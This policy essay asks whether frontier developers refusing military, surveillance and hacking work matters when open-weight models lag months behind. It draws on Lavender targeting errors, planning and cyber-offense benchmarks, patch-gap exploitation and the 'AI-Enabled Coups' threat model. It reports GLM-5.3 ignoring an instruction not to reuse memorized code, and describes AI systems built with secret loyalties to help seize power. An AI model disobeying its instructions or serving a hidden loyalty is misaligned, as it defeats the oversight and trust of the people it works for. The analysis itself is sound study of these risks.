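The best-known target-nomination systems are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly produce long lists of targets for a human to approve. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender compared people in Gaza with known militants, gave each person a score, and at one point had marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. The officers said the military approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

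If the account is right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Some of the causes that the officers described had little to do with how advanced the model was:

- The military chose the score above which somebody counted as a militant. A lower cutoff made the list longer and added people with weaker links to Hamas.
- The training data included employees of a Hamas-run ministry whom one of the officers did not consider militants, so the system learned to flag people like them.
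- Phones change hands, and the system could mistake a phone's new owner for the previous one.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

Checking each of the 37,000 names for an hour would have occupied only about 19 people for a year. A newer model might have caught some mistakes, for instance by noticing that a phone's owner had started talking about a different family. But a military that accepts a 20-second check might well use a better model to make the list longer instead of more accurate.

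Error rates can be much lower when the signal is clear and another source can confirm it. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones and small AI models to recognize drones and missiles by sound, and CSIS gives its false-alarm rate as 1.6%. An engine's sound is fairly distinctive, and operators can switch on a radar to check, whereas no instrument can confirm in the same way that somebody is a militant.

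A target list that a human approves also falls outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon, as the campaigner Peter Asaro notes in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons would therefore not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to prepare such a list. To prevent this, a developer would have to refuse a good deal of ordinary intelligence analysis, and a government could still build a system like Lavender without a language model.

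### Do newer language models plan better?

Planners work at a headquarters, so they can use the largest model their government can get. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave 20 models the documents for ten invented crises. Each model had to write a mission analysis, in which a military staff sets out its tasks, limits and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Another model graded the results against 1,257 requirements written by experts. A perfect brief scores 1, and certain mistakes subtract points. These are some of the scores:

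| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 0.574 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.514 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, Chinese | 0.505 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0.485 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight, Chinese | 0.481 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open-weight, American | 0.434 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight, Chinese | 0.359 |

GPT-6 Astra clearly outscored GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were about level with GPT-6 Astra, and even the American Nemotron scored higher than GPT-5.4. The margin of error is about ±0.08, so the test could miss a moderate lag. The results give little reason to think a government planning with the best open-weight models would be far behind.

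The older model also did better with more space. The researchers limited briefs to 3,000 words, and when they removed the limit, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.493, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's score with the limit. Officers using the older model could thus make up the difference by reading a brief two and a half times as long. (GPT-6 Astra improved without the limit too, to about 0.56.)

None of the models was good enough to work alone. Muse Spark 1.3 missed about 40% of the points a brief should contain, and the models typically made three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. On average, the models included 58% of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. The study has no briefs by human planners for comparison. A planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, so a flawed draft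 might still save the team a lot of time.

Anthropic's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs. The model scored 0.428 with those briefs included and 0.510 without them. A government running downloaded weights wouldn't face a developer's filter.

The gap was wider when Li and colleagues tested whether models' recommendations followed the laws of war in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. Three closed models made legally acceptable recommendations 85–92% of the time, three large open-weight models 76–82%, and three small ones 31–39%. Llama 4 Maverick, the oldest of the large models, made legally unacceptable recommendations 24% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, which may have raised its score. Compressing the small models to run faster made them much worse. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 31%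 to 7.5% and still took 17 seconds per decision.

It is hard to say what would make one model better than another at giving advice in a nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models how far a state should escalate. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the eight, was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

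Small changes to a simulation can matter more than the choice of model. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 led a state through simulated crises. Its median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. Experts haven't agreed on how good a model must be for this work, so there is no threshold for calculating how far a supplier can lag behind the frontier and still be good enough.

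### Not reliable enough for whom?

These results broadly support Amodei's claim that frontier models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A government that takes the law seriously wouldn't accept an 8% rate of illegal recommendations, even if the true rate in combat were somewhat lower. Such a government needs a more reliable model than any now at the frontier, so it loses nothing when suppliers refuse until a frontier model becomes reliable enough.

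A government that accepts more errors can use an older model now. If targeting errors fell at the pace estimated from CAISI's scores, a government that tolerates one wrong target in ten could use a model about 14 months older than a government that tolerates only one in 1,000. This is only an illustration, because CAISI tested skills such as coding and science, and errors in identifying targets on camera in smoke or darkness may not decline at the same pace.

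Refusal by frontier developers therefore affects how well autonomous weapons work more than whether they exist. Russia built the Zaporizhzhia drone from a cheap civilian computer and software that recognizes particular objects. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which selects targets independently and has no equipment for operator control. Projects like these often start with volunteers and civilian engineers, and the state expands the ones that work in battle.

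A frontier model might eventually help targeting software assess the whole situation. Software that recognizes a soldier may not detect that he is surrendering, or that the truck beside him is evacuating the wounded. A military can make up for misses by launching more drones, but that also multiplies attacks on the wrong people. Better judgment would matter most to a government that wants to avoid those attacks.

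More reliable targeting would do little to restrain a government that wants to hit civilians. Local officials told the New York Times that Russia had been testing its autonomous drones on civilian objects such as gas pumps and propane tanks. One drone in Zaporizhzhia missed a propane tank that a more reliable drone would presumably have hit.

Refusal could make these weapons more dangerous. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon research how to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. If a developer refuses even that work, a government may deploy a less reliable system. But a military would probably use a more reliable weapon more often. If a better model halved the rate of wrong targets per attack but led to three times as many attacks, the number of wrong targets would rise by 50%.

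An AI developer's refusal to put its model in weapons also leaves a large gap, because engineers can still use an ordinary coding assistant to write a drone's guidance software or build the simulations in which they train it. The finished drone contains no frontier model, and the AI developer may never learn what the code was for.

### Would large swarms need a frontier model?

The best argument that frontier models are necessary concerns weapons that work together. A thousand drones could divide up targets, react to losses and change plans when the enemy moves. CSIS expects real swarms, in which drones communicate and adapt together, to require substantial advances in both AI and communications. Scientific American notes that Claude Opus 4.6 can split a complex task among AI agents working in parallel, and suggests that the military could use this ability to map an insurgent supply chain.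 A model that can manage hundreds of software agents might also learn to manage hundreds of drones. If so, refusal could deny a government an entire type of weapon.

Simple coordination already exists without frontier models. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian units have carried out more than a hundred missions with Swarmer's software, which lets a group of drones determine which one strikes first. According to Firstpost, the units usually fly three drones together and have used up to eight, and tests have involved 25. The software cut the number of operators for a mission from nine to three. V2U drones appear to recognize one another by visual markings, so they need no radio to stay in a group.

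Using more drones doesn't automatically require a smarter model. Matching a thousand drones to a thousand known targets with the shortest total flying distance is a standard mathematical problem, and an ordinary computer can solve it in seconds. Deciding what to do is harder when the targets turn out to be decoys, half the drones are lost and the original aim no longer makes sense.

A frontier model could help with those decisions from a command center, where its size and power use hardly matter, but it would need a working connection to the drones. If jamming cuts the connection, the drones can use only the small models they carry. A frontier model would then be most useful before launch, but planners often have hours at that stage and can let an older model try several times. The frontier model would have a larger advantage where communications survive, such as in attacks on an opponent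 with poor jamming equipment.

Nobody has publicly shown a frontier model directing a large swarm in combat, so the tolerable lag for that task can't yet be more than zero. If it becomes possible, the threshold is likely to move, because defenders will use AI to coordinate their own interceptors. A government using models six months behind the frontier could probably overwhelm a weak opponent, but it might lose to an opponent with the newest models.

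## Which tasks are out of reach for a supplier six months behind?

In December 2026, a supplier six months behind the frontier has models roughly as capable as the best ones were in June. They can't do tasks that frontier models first managed after June, and they are at a disadvantage against opponents with newer models. Most surveillance, censorship and drone guidance involves neither such tasks nor such opponents. Hacking often involves both, and researchers have measured it better than any other sensitive use.

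### How far behind are open-weight models in hacking?

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from two types of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

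In the other type of test, AISI had models carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and not among the best at hacking. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

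AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or can't follow a long plan. Either weakness would make a government's attack fail, so the longer lag is probably the better guide for anyone who wants a model to work alone.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models lagged closed ones by six to seven months. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, also in April, and by October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

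The lag may not have grown between July and October, because the two figures were measured differently. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, about seven weeks after Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. GLM-5.3 would have been about five months behind if Epoch AI had counted back from its launch.

*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the security firm Irregular gave it 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents, it completed only three at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

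Memorization may explain part of the difference. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code memorized from training. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort the measured lag. But a government that wants to break into a rival's private software can't count on that code having been in the model's training data, so a high score on public software may be a very poor guide to whether the model would succeed.

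### How can a short lag produce a score of zero?

The most lopsided result comes from UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 in July. They gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, and had them try to turn each one into a working attack. At the highest level of success, an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached this level on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 didn't reach it on any.

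Kimi K3 also fell well short in the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

A model that lags by only a few months can be much less capable if frontier models have just improved quickly. The closed models that AISI had matched with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Kimi K3 came out in July, so it would have missed the whole jump if it lagged by a little over three months. AISI had warned that its four-to-seven-month figure didn't predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the April advances.

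The size of the jump shows up in a rough calculation. Zero successes out of 41 doesn't prove that Kimi K3 could never succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 7% would score zero about one time in 20. But even the difference between 7% and the best models' 49% is about 440 points on CAISI's scale. At the average pace estimated earlier, the frontier would take more than seven months to gain that much. (This treats the 41 tasks as independent, although they all involve the same piece of software.)

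Partial credit can also make complete failure look like a mediocre score. The test gives credit for 16 levels of progress, according to TechInformed, and Kimi K3 scored 32% overall by reaching the lower ones. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Counting steps can also overstate progress. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 has completed about half the steps, but TechInformed notes that the later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

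For a government that wants a working attack, 32% is no use unless its own experts can finish the job. A large intelligence agency employs such experts, so it would lose less by using Kimi K3 than a small country without them. The lag matters most when a government hopes to use AI instead of skilled people.

The government could afford many more attempts with a lagging model, but they would do little to make up for the lag if the model kept getting stuck in the same place. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the government could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then tended to get stuck in the same place.

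The score of zero was also out of date within a few months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in alarm about Chinese models, but Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 only a little below Mythos Preview. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to build such attacks by letting it practice in controlled environments. A government that was refused Mythos Preview in April could therefore download something similar about five months later, though by then the best closed models were ahead of both.

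### Defenders also have the newest models

A government with a lagging supplier has to attack software that others have already searched for vulnerabilities with better models. Anthropic described an early case in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla considered 14 of them highly severe and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

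AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. The lagging government can't use any flaw that defenders repair before its own model catches up. So although GLM-5.3 was about as capable in September as Mythos Preview had been in April, it was probably less useful for attacking well-maintained software, which had become harder to attack in the meantime.

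A supplier six months behind may still be able to help attack people who haven't installed the latest patches. Software makers often publish a patch before it reaches all their users, and attackers can learn from it. Anthropic tested whether models could exploit this delay. Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows patches. Anthropic's less capable public models, with their safeguards off, also produced some, but fewer.

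*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could compromise six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, before the published repairs had reached users. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, think better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

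The newest models may make old ones more useful against careless targets. As defenders repair more flaws, they publish more repairs, and each one reveals a flaw that attackers can use against anyone who hasn't installed it. A government that wants any way into a large, badly run ministry may therefore do well with a model six months or a year behind. UK AISI and CAISI judged even Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once given initial access. Getting into one particular well-protected phone takes a flaw that nobody has repaired, and is much more likely to require the newest model.

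Lambert (2026), a critic of AI alarm, doubts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that access to a Mythos-level model changes as much as people feared. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence of new harm, and he had concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After a wave of severe vulnerability disclosures in October, he still mostly held this view, but nervously. However, visible harm is a poor measure of what a model is worth to a government, because successful spy agencies try to keep their work hidden, while criminals who steal money or shut down a hospital get noticed.

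### A supplier that chose to be weaker at hacking

A model's overall lag can also mislead a government when the developer has deliberately held back one skill. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept the model's general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

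Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. On CAISI's scale that is a loss of about 140 points, or roughly two and a half months of frontier progress. The model lost little or nothing in ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. So a government that chose Kimi K3.1 Pro because Raschka measured it at only 93 days behind the frontier might find it worse at hacking than expected.

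But the cuts wouldn't stop a determined government. The released Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better than Kimi K3, and the government could download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 instead. Moonshot also had a narrower aim than refusing to help with hacking. By its own figures, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which was enough to avoid setting a new record for open weights.

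A government could also train the skill back in. Moonshot's stronger version shows that the same basic model can learn it from suitable training material, and an agency with years of hacking experience has plenty of that. The Chinese government might not need to do the training if Moonshot still has the stronger version and is willing to hand it over. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before Moonshot's announcement. If they take effect, foreign governments may get Chinese open-weight models that are increasingly weak at hacking, while China's own agencies keep the full versions.

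### Code-breaking: finding a method and using it

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported. The attack needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

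That same week, American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

A supplier six months behind the public frontier would be even further behind an unreleased model like the one Anthropic used. If a government wants to be the first to discover a new attack, the tolerable lag is therefore close to zero, and refusal by frontier developers can stop it. But once the mathematics of an attack is published, a government can use it with an old model or with no AI at all.

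Being first matters most for secret discoveries. If only one government knows how to break a code, it can read its rivals' messages until they find out and change their encryption. If frontier developers refuse to help a government break codes but let defenders search for weaknesses, the defenders will probably find them first and start changing their encryption.

Suppose the late government finds the attack by itself six months after its rivals begin switching, and that they need five years to switch all their systems at a steady rate. With these invented numbers, 90% of the systems would still be vulnerable. That figure is too optimistic for the late government, because armies and intelligence agencies would probably switch their most important systems first. The government could also decrypt messages it had recorded before the switch. The six-month delay would do little to protect a spy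 named in a ten-year-old message, but a plan for a military attack the following week could be worthless by the time the government read it.

### Weapons research usually takes longer than the lag

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well newer and older models design weapons. The closest evidence is on ordinary research tasks. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, and none reliably met its standards. Mantell and Stewart report that closed frontier models did best on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. If weapons research is similar, open-weight models may be further behind there than they are on general indexes.

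A physical weapon also has to work outside a computer. If a new missile takes eight years to design, test and manufacture, a lagging model that delays the program by six months makes it about 6% longer. The delay can do far more harm if a rival fields the missile first and wins a war with it, but model lag would rarely decide who fields it first. Being six months behind matters more when the design is nearly the entire product, as it is with an attack on software or encryption.

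### Work that nobody supervises

A government might also want AI to replace officials or soldiers for days or weeks at a time. A lagging supplier is at a serious disadvantage here because small differences in reliability add up over long tasks.

Mozilla puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at about 12 hours. According to Mozilla, both closed and open-weight models could do tasks of less than eight hours, only closed models could do tasks of eight to 12 hours, and neither could do longer tasks.

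Those hours are already out of date, since Opus 4.6 came out in February. If the frontier's horizon went on doubling every five and a half months, it would be about 42 hours in December, and a supplier six months behind would have a horizon of about 20 hours. The table shows what this would mean if a model had a constant risk of failure throughout a task:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Frontier model succeeds | Supplier six months behind succeeds |
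|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | 88% | 76% |
| One working week (40 hours) | 52% | 25% |
| One working month (170 hours) | 6% | 0.3% |

The last row is the least certain, because it extrapolates furthest and researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant. METR's measurements also come largely from software tasks, which have clearer goals than much of an official's work. Still, the pattern is likely to hold. The older model is only an inconvenience if somebody checks its work every evening, since it leaves about twice as many failures to fix. It almost never succeeds when its work goes unchecked for a month, although the frontier model also does poorly over that period.

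Disobedience could be as much of a problem as incompetence. In one set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A government that gave such a model an official's powers couldn't be sure that the model would follow instructions. Irregular doesn't say that newer closed models would do better on this test, so the result may be a reason to distrust unsupervised AI in general.

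### Does a coup need the newest models?

Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, which is one reason a leader might want to do without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI endangers democracy because people who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and AI that could do those others' work would remove this obstacle. The study covers heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies.

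"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main risks. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have secret loyalties that somebody built into them, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most advanced systems. A group with exclusive access could use AI for planning, hacking and weapons development that nobody else could match, which would put the people who would normally resist a coup at a severe disadvantage.

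A willing supplier six months behind can't give a government that kind of advantage, especially if its model is open-weight and everyone can download it. If the frontier developers refuse to help the leader but keep serving the courts, the legislature and the rest of society, the leader's opponents will have better models. On this argument, refusal is useful even if the leader soon gets a model that is good enough for most government work.

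Relying on this has two problems. A leader who already commands the army and the police may not need better AI than the opposition, since judges with an excellent model still have no armed force. And if a company refuses to supply its best model to anybody, its own executives have exclusive access, which Davidson and colleagues also consider dangerous. They favor giving several independent groups access to advanced capabilities, so that none of them can use a monopoly to take over.

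The threshold for replacing reluctant officials is roughly fixed. The leader needs models that can do the officials' jobs, and it matters little whether somebody else has better ones. Suppose a government replaces 10,000 officials with AI and divides the work into day-long tasks. If the success rates in the table are right and somebody notices each failure, about 1,200 tasks a day would need redoing with a frontier model and about 2,400 with a model six months behind. If one loyal person can redo one task a day, the older model would double the number of loyal people the leader needs, but the leader would still need only about a quarter as many people as before.

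## How much is the delay from refusal worth?

If some willing supplier will eventually match whatever the leading developers withhold, refusing may only postpone the use. Dwarkesh Patel draws this conclusion from his argument about surveillance with year-old models in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). He expects some vendor to be willing and able to help the government a year later, whatever the leading companies refuse.

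Patel still called Anthropic's refusal valuable and commendable. He thinks that once mass surveillance is technically possible, only a shared expectation that the government won't do it will protect people, and that refusals help create that expectation. So he values the example Anthropic set more than any delay.

### Does refusal only postpone?

Patel's conclusion follows if the refused task requires a fixed level of capability, willing suppliers keep improving, the government can install what they offer, and nothing important changes while it waits.

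The AI capability needed to watch cameras is close to fixed, but Patel ranks mass surveillance as only about the tenth scariest thing a government could do with control over AI. The argument doesn't extend to tasks such as hacking, where defenders keep raising the capability an attacker needs.

Some observers doubt that willing suppliers will keep up. According to Cognitive Revolution, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Chinese companies won't catch up soon even if they get many more chips. But even if their lag doubled from six months to twelve, willing suppliers' models could still do a task that requires a fixed level of capability and that frontier models first managed 18 months ago.

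Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, guessed in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that a very large open-weight model might need 80 servers, costing $100,000 a day in total. He said whoever ran it would also need the software and expertise to turn it into something like Claude. The servers would cost about $37 million a year, which would deter most city police forces but not the Pentagon.

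Refusal can also delay a government by less than the lag suggests if the government was already waiting for prices to fall. Patel expects the cost of watching every camera to drop from $30 billion to $3 billion in a year. A government willing to spend only $3 billion would wait that year anyway, so a twelve-month refusal over the same period would not delay it.

### Can anyone use the extra months?

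Patel's last premise, that nothing important changes in the meantime, is the easiest to challenge. A court, a legislature or the voters might act before the delay ends. But six months is short compared with how long they usually take:

| Event | Timing |
|---|---|
| A California court ruled for Anthropic | Five to six months after the Pentagon's designation |
| The appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic | Nearly seven months after the designation |
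| Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records | Two years after Edward Snowden revealed it |
| Americans elect a new House of Representatives | Every two years |

Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, but people can't easily sue over government surveillance they don't know about. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that American courts have broadly declined to let anyone challenge the president's claimed power to order foreign-intelligence surveillance.

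New laws are unlikely to arrive within six months either. Amodei welcomed policymakers' growing openness to action on AI, but worried that their early steps were at least a year behind the technology. A six-month delay that starts at a random time has a 25% chance of including a congressional election. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. If every other developer had joined it, a six-month delay would have ended about ten weeks before the November elections.

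Even a longer delay helps only if preventing a surveillance program is easier than ending one, which it probably is. The Bush administration began collecting phone records in bulk after the September 2001 attacks, and Congress didn't stop the practice until 2015. But Congress acted because Snowden's disclosures caused a scandal, and that kind of scandal can't happen before a program exists.

### Are weaker models harder to abuse in secret?

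A government that uses a weaker model while it waits needs more people to check the results, and that extra work preserves some protection against searches of everyone's data. Astral Codex Ten says scale and cost were the strongest disincentive to such searches in the past, and Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* argues that much of what people consider secure has depended on the effort needed to analyze it.

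More staff also means more people who might object or talk to a journalist. In the earlier example of screening a population, spending a week investigating each person the system flagged took about 50,000 staff at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 5,000 at 0.1%. Suppose each staff member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the program in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 99% with the larger staff and 39% with the smaller one. The leak rate is invented, but a tenfold difference in staff could clearly matter.

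The drawback is that the weaker system is easier to notice partly because it investigates ten times as many innocent people. Exposure also deters only governments that fear it, and a government that wants to frighten its critics may be happy for them to know about the program.

### What do voters and other companies learn?

A public refusal can have effects that outlast the delay. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argued in March that Anthropic might win a legal precedent protecting the whole AI industry from economic coercion.

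Anthropic has so far won in California but lost in Washington. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that ruling stands, other companies may learn mainly that refusing is dangerous. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in February that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies how far the government was willing to go.

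The evidence that the public is sympathetic is better. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies limit what the military does with their tools as supported leaving the military free to choose. But people who agree with a company in a poll may not change their vote over it. Strange Loop Canon considered the extra attention the best result of the dispute, but only a first step.

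These benefits don't depend on how far behind the willing supplier is, but a developer that refuses quietly misses them and gets only the delay. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours, so Anthropic's refusal gained almost no time, yet it still started a public argument about surveillance. OpenAI and Microsoft even supported Anthropic's legal challenge.

### Refusing again with every new model

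If all the leading developers refuse to allow the same use of each new model, they can keep the government behind the frontier indefinitely. The lag stops mattering for a task like watching cameras once the willing supplier's model is good enough, but in a contest such as hacking it gives defenders a lasting head start.

Software companies can use a head start to repair flaws, but it is less clear that ordinary citizens could use one against surveillance, because they have no comparable repair for a camera in a public street. Patel had hoped that AI would help citizens check the government as much as it helps the government monitor them, but he doubts it. He thinks AI adds to whatever power people already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence.

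Repeated refusal is also hard to sustain because a single willing frontier developer ends it. Suppose there are four frontier developers, and each has a 90% chance of refusing with each new generation of models. The chance that all four refuse is 66% for one generation, but only 19% for four generations in a row. This assumes that they decide independently. If each refusal encouraged the others, as Patel hopes, all four would be more likely to keep refusing.

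### Shouldn't the law decide?

Some critics of Anthropic think that elected officials, not companies, should decide what the military may do with AI. Wiblin attributes the strongest version of this argument to Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey points out that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and he wants the government to decide. Ben Thompson's newsletter, Stratechery, called Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable". According to Platformer, a senior official told CNN that the Pentagon, as the end user, was responsible for legality.

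Patel partly agrees. He compares Anthropic's terms to Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's Starlink internet service during a war Musk considered unjust. No military could accept that, and Patel says he would probably have stopped using Claude too if he had been the secretary. Wiblin replies that Anthropic's contract didn't allow it to cut off Claude suddenly, and that people in a democracy should be free to decline work they oppose. Luckey's objection is strong against a company that wants a say in military operations, but much weaker against one that only declines to sell.

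Congress could settle much of this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, blames the dispute on Congress's failure to set substantive rules for military AI. Patel also wants laws on how the government may use AI and considers them the only lasting protection. Unlike a refusal, which binds only the company that makes it, a law can stop every supplier from helping with a use.

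But existing law permits much of what Anthropic refused. Astral Codex Ten explains that agencies can analyze most data they buy from companies, except some phone-location records. Rules about autonomous weapons are mainly Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate". Until Congress acts, anyone who prefers law to corporate refusal has to accept these gaps. Even a good law can fail if officials interpret it in secret, as they did to justify collecting phone records.

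### What does the refusing company lose?

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but later lost most of its work for the department. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic says Defense Secretary Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny. Patel lists other means of punishing a company, including permits for the power plants its data centers need, antitrust enforcement, and pressure on its chip suppliers and funders.

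Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, warned in March that the government's threats, taken literally, would stop Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic and Amazon from providing it with cloud services. He added that the government doesn't have that power. This worst outcome hasn't happened, and Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that agencies outside the Pentagon have kept using Claude.

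A company can still lose a lot from a bad relationship with the government. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, which leaves plenty of room for informal rewards and punishments. *AI #176 Part 2* (thezvi) quotes a report that the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models, even as its departing AI adviser ruled out a formal licensing system.

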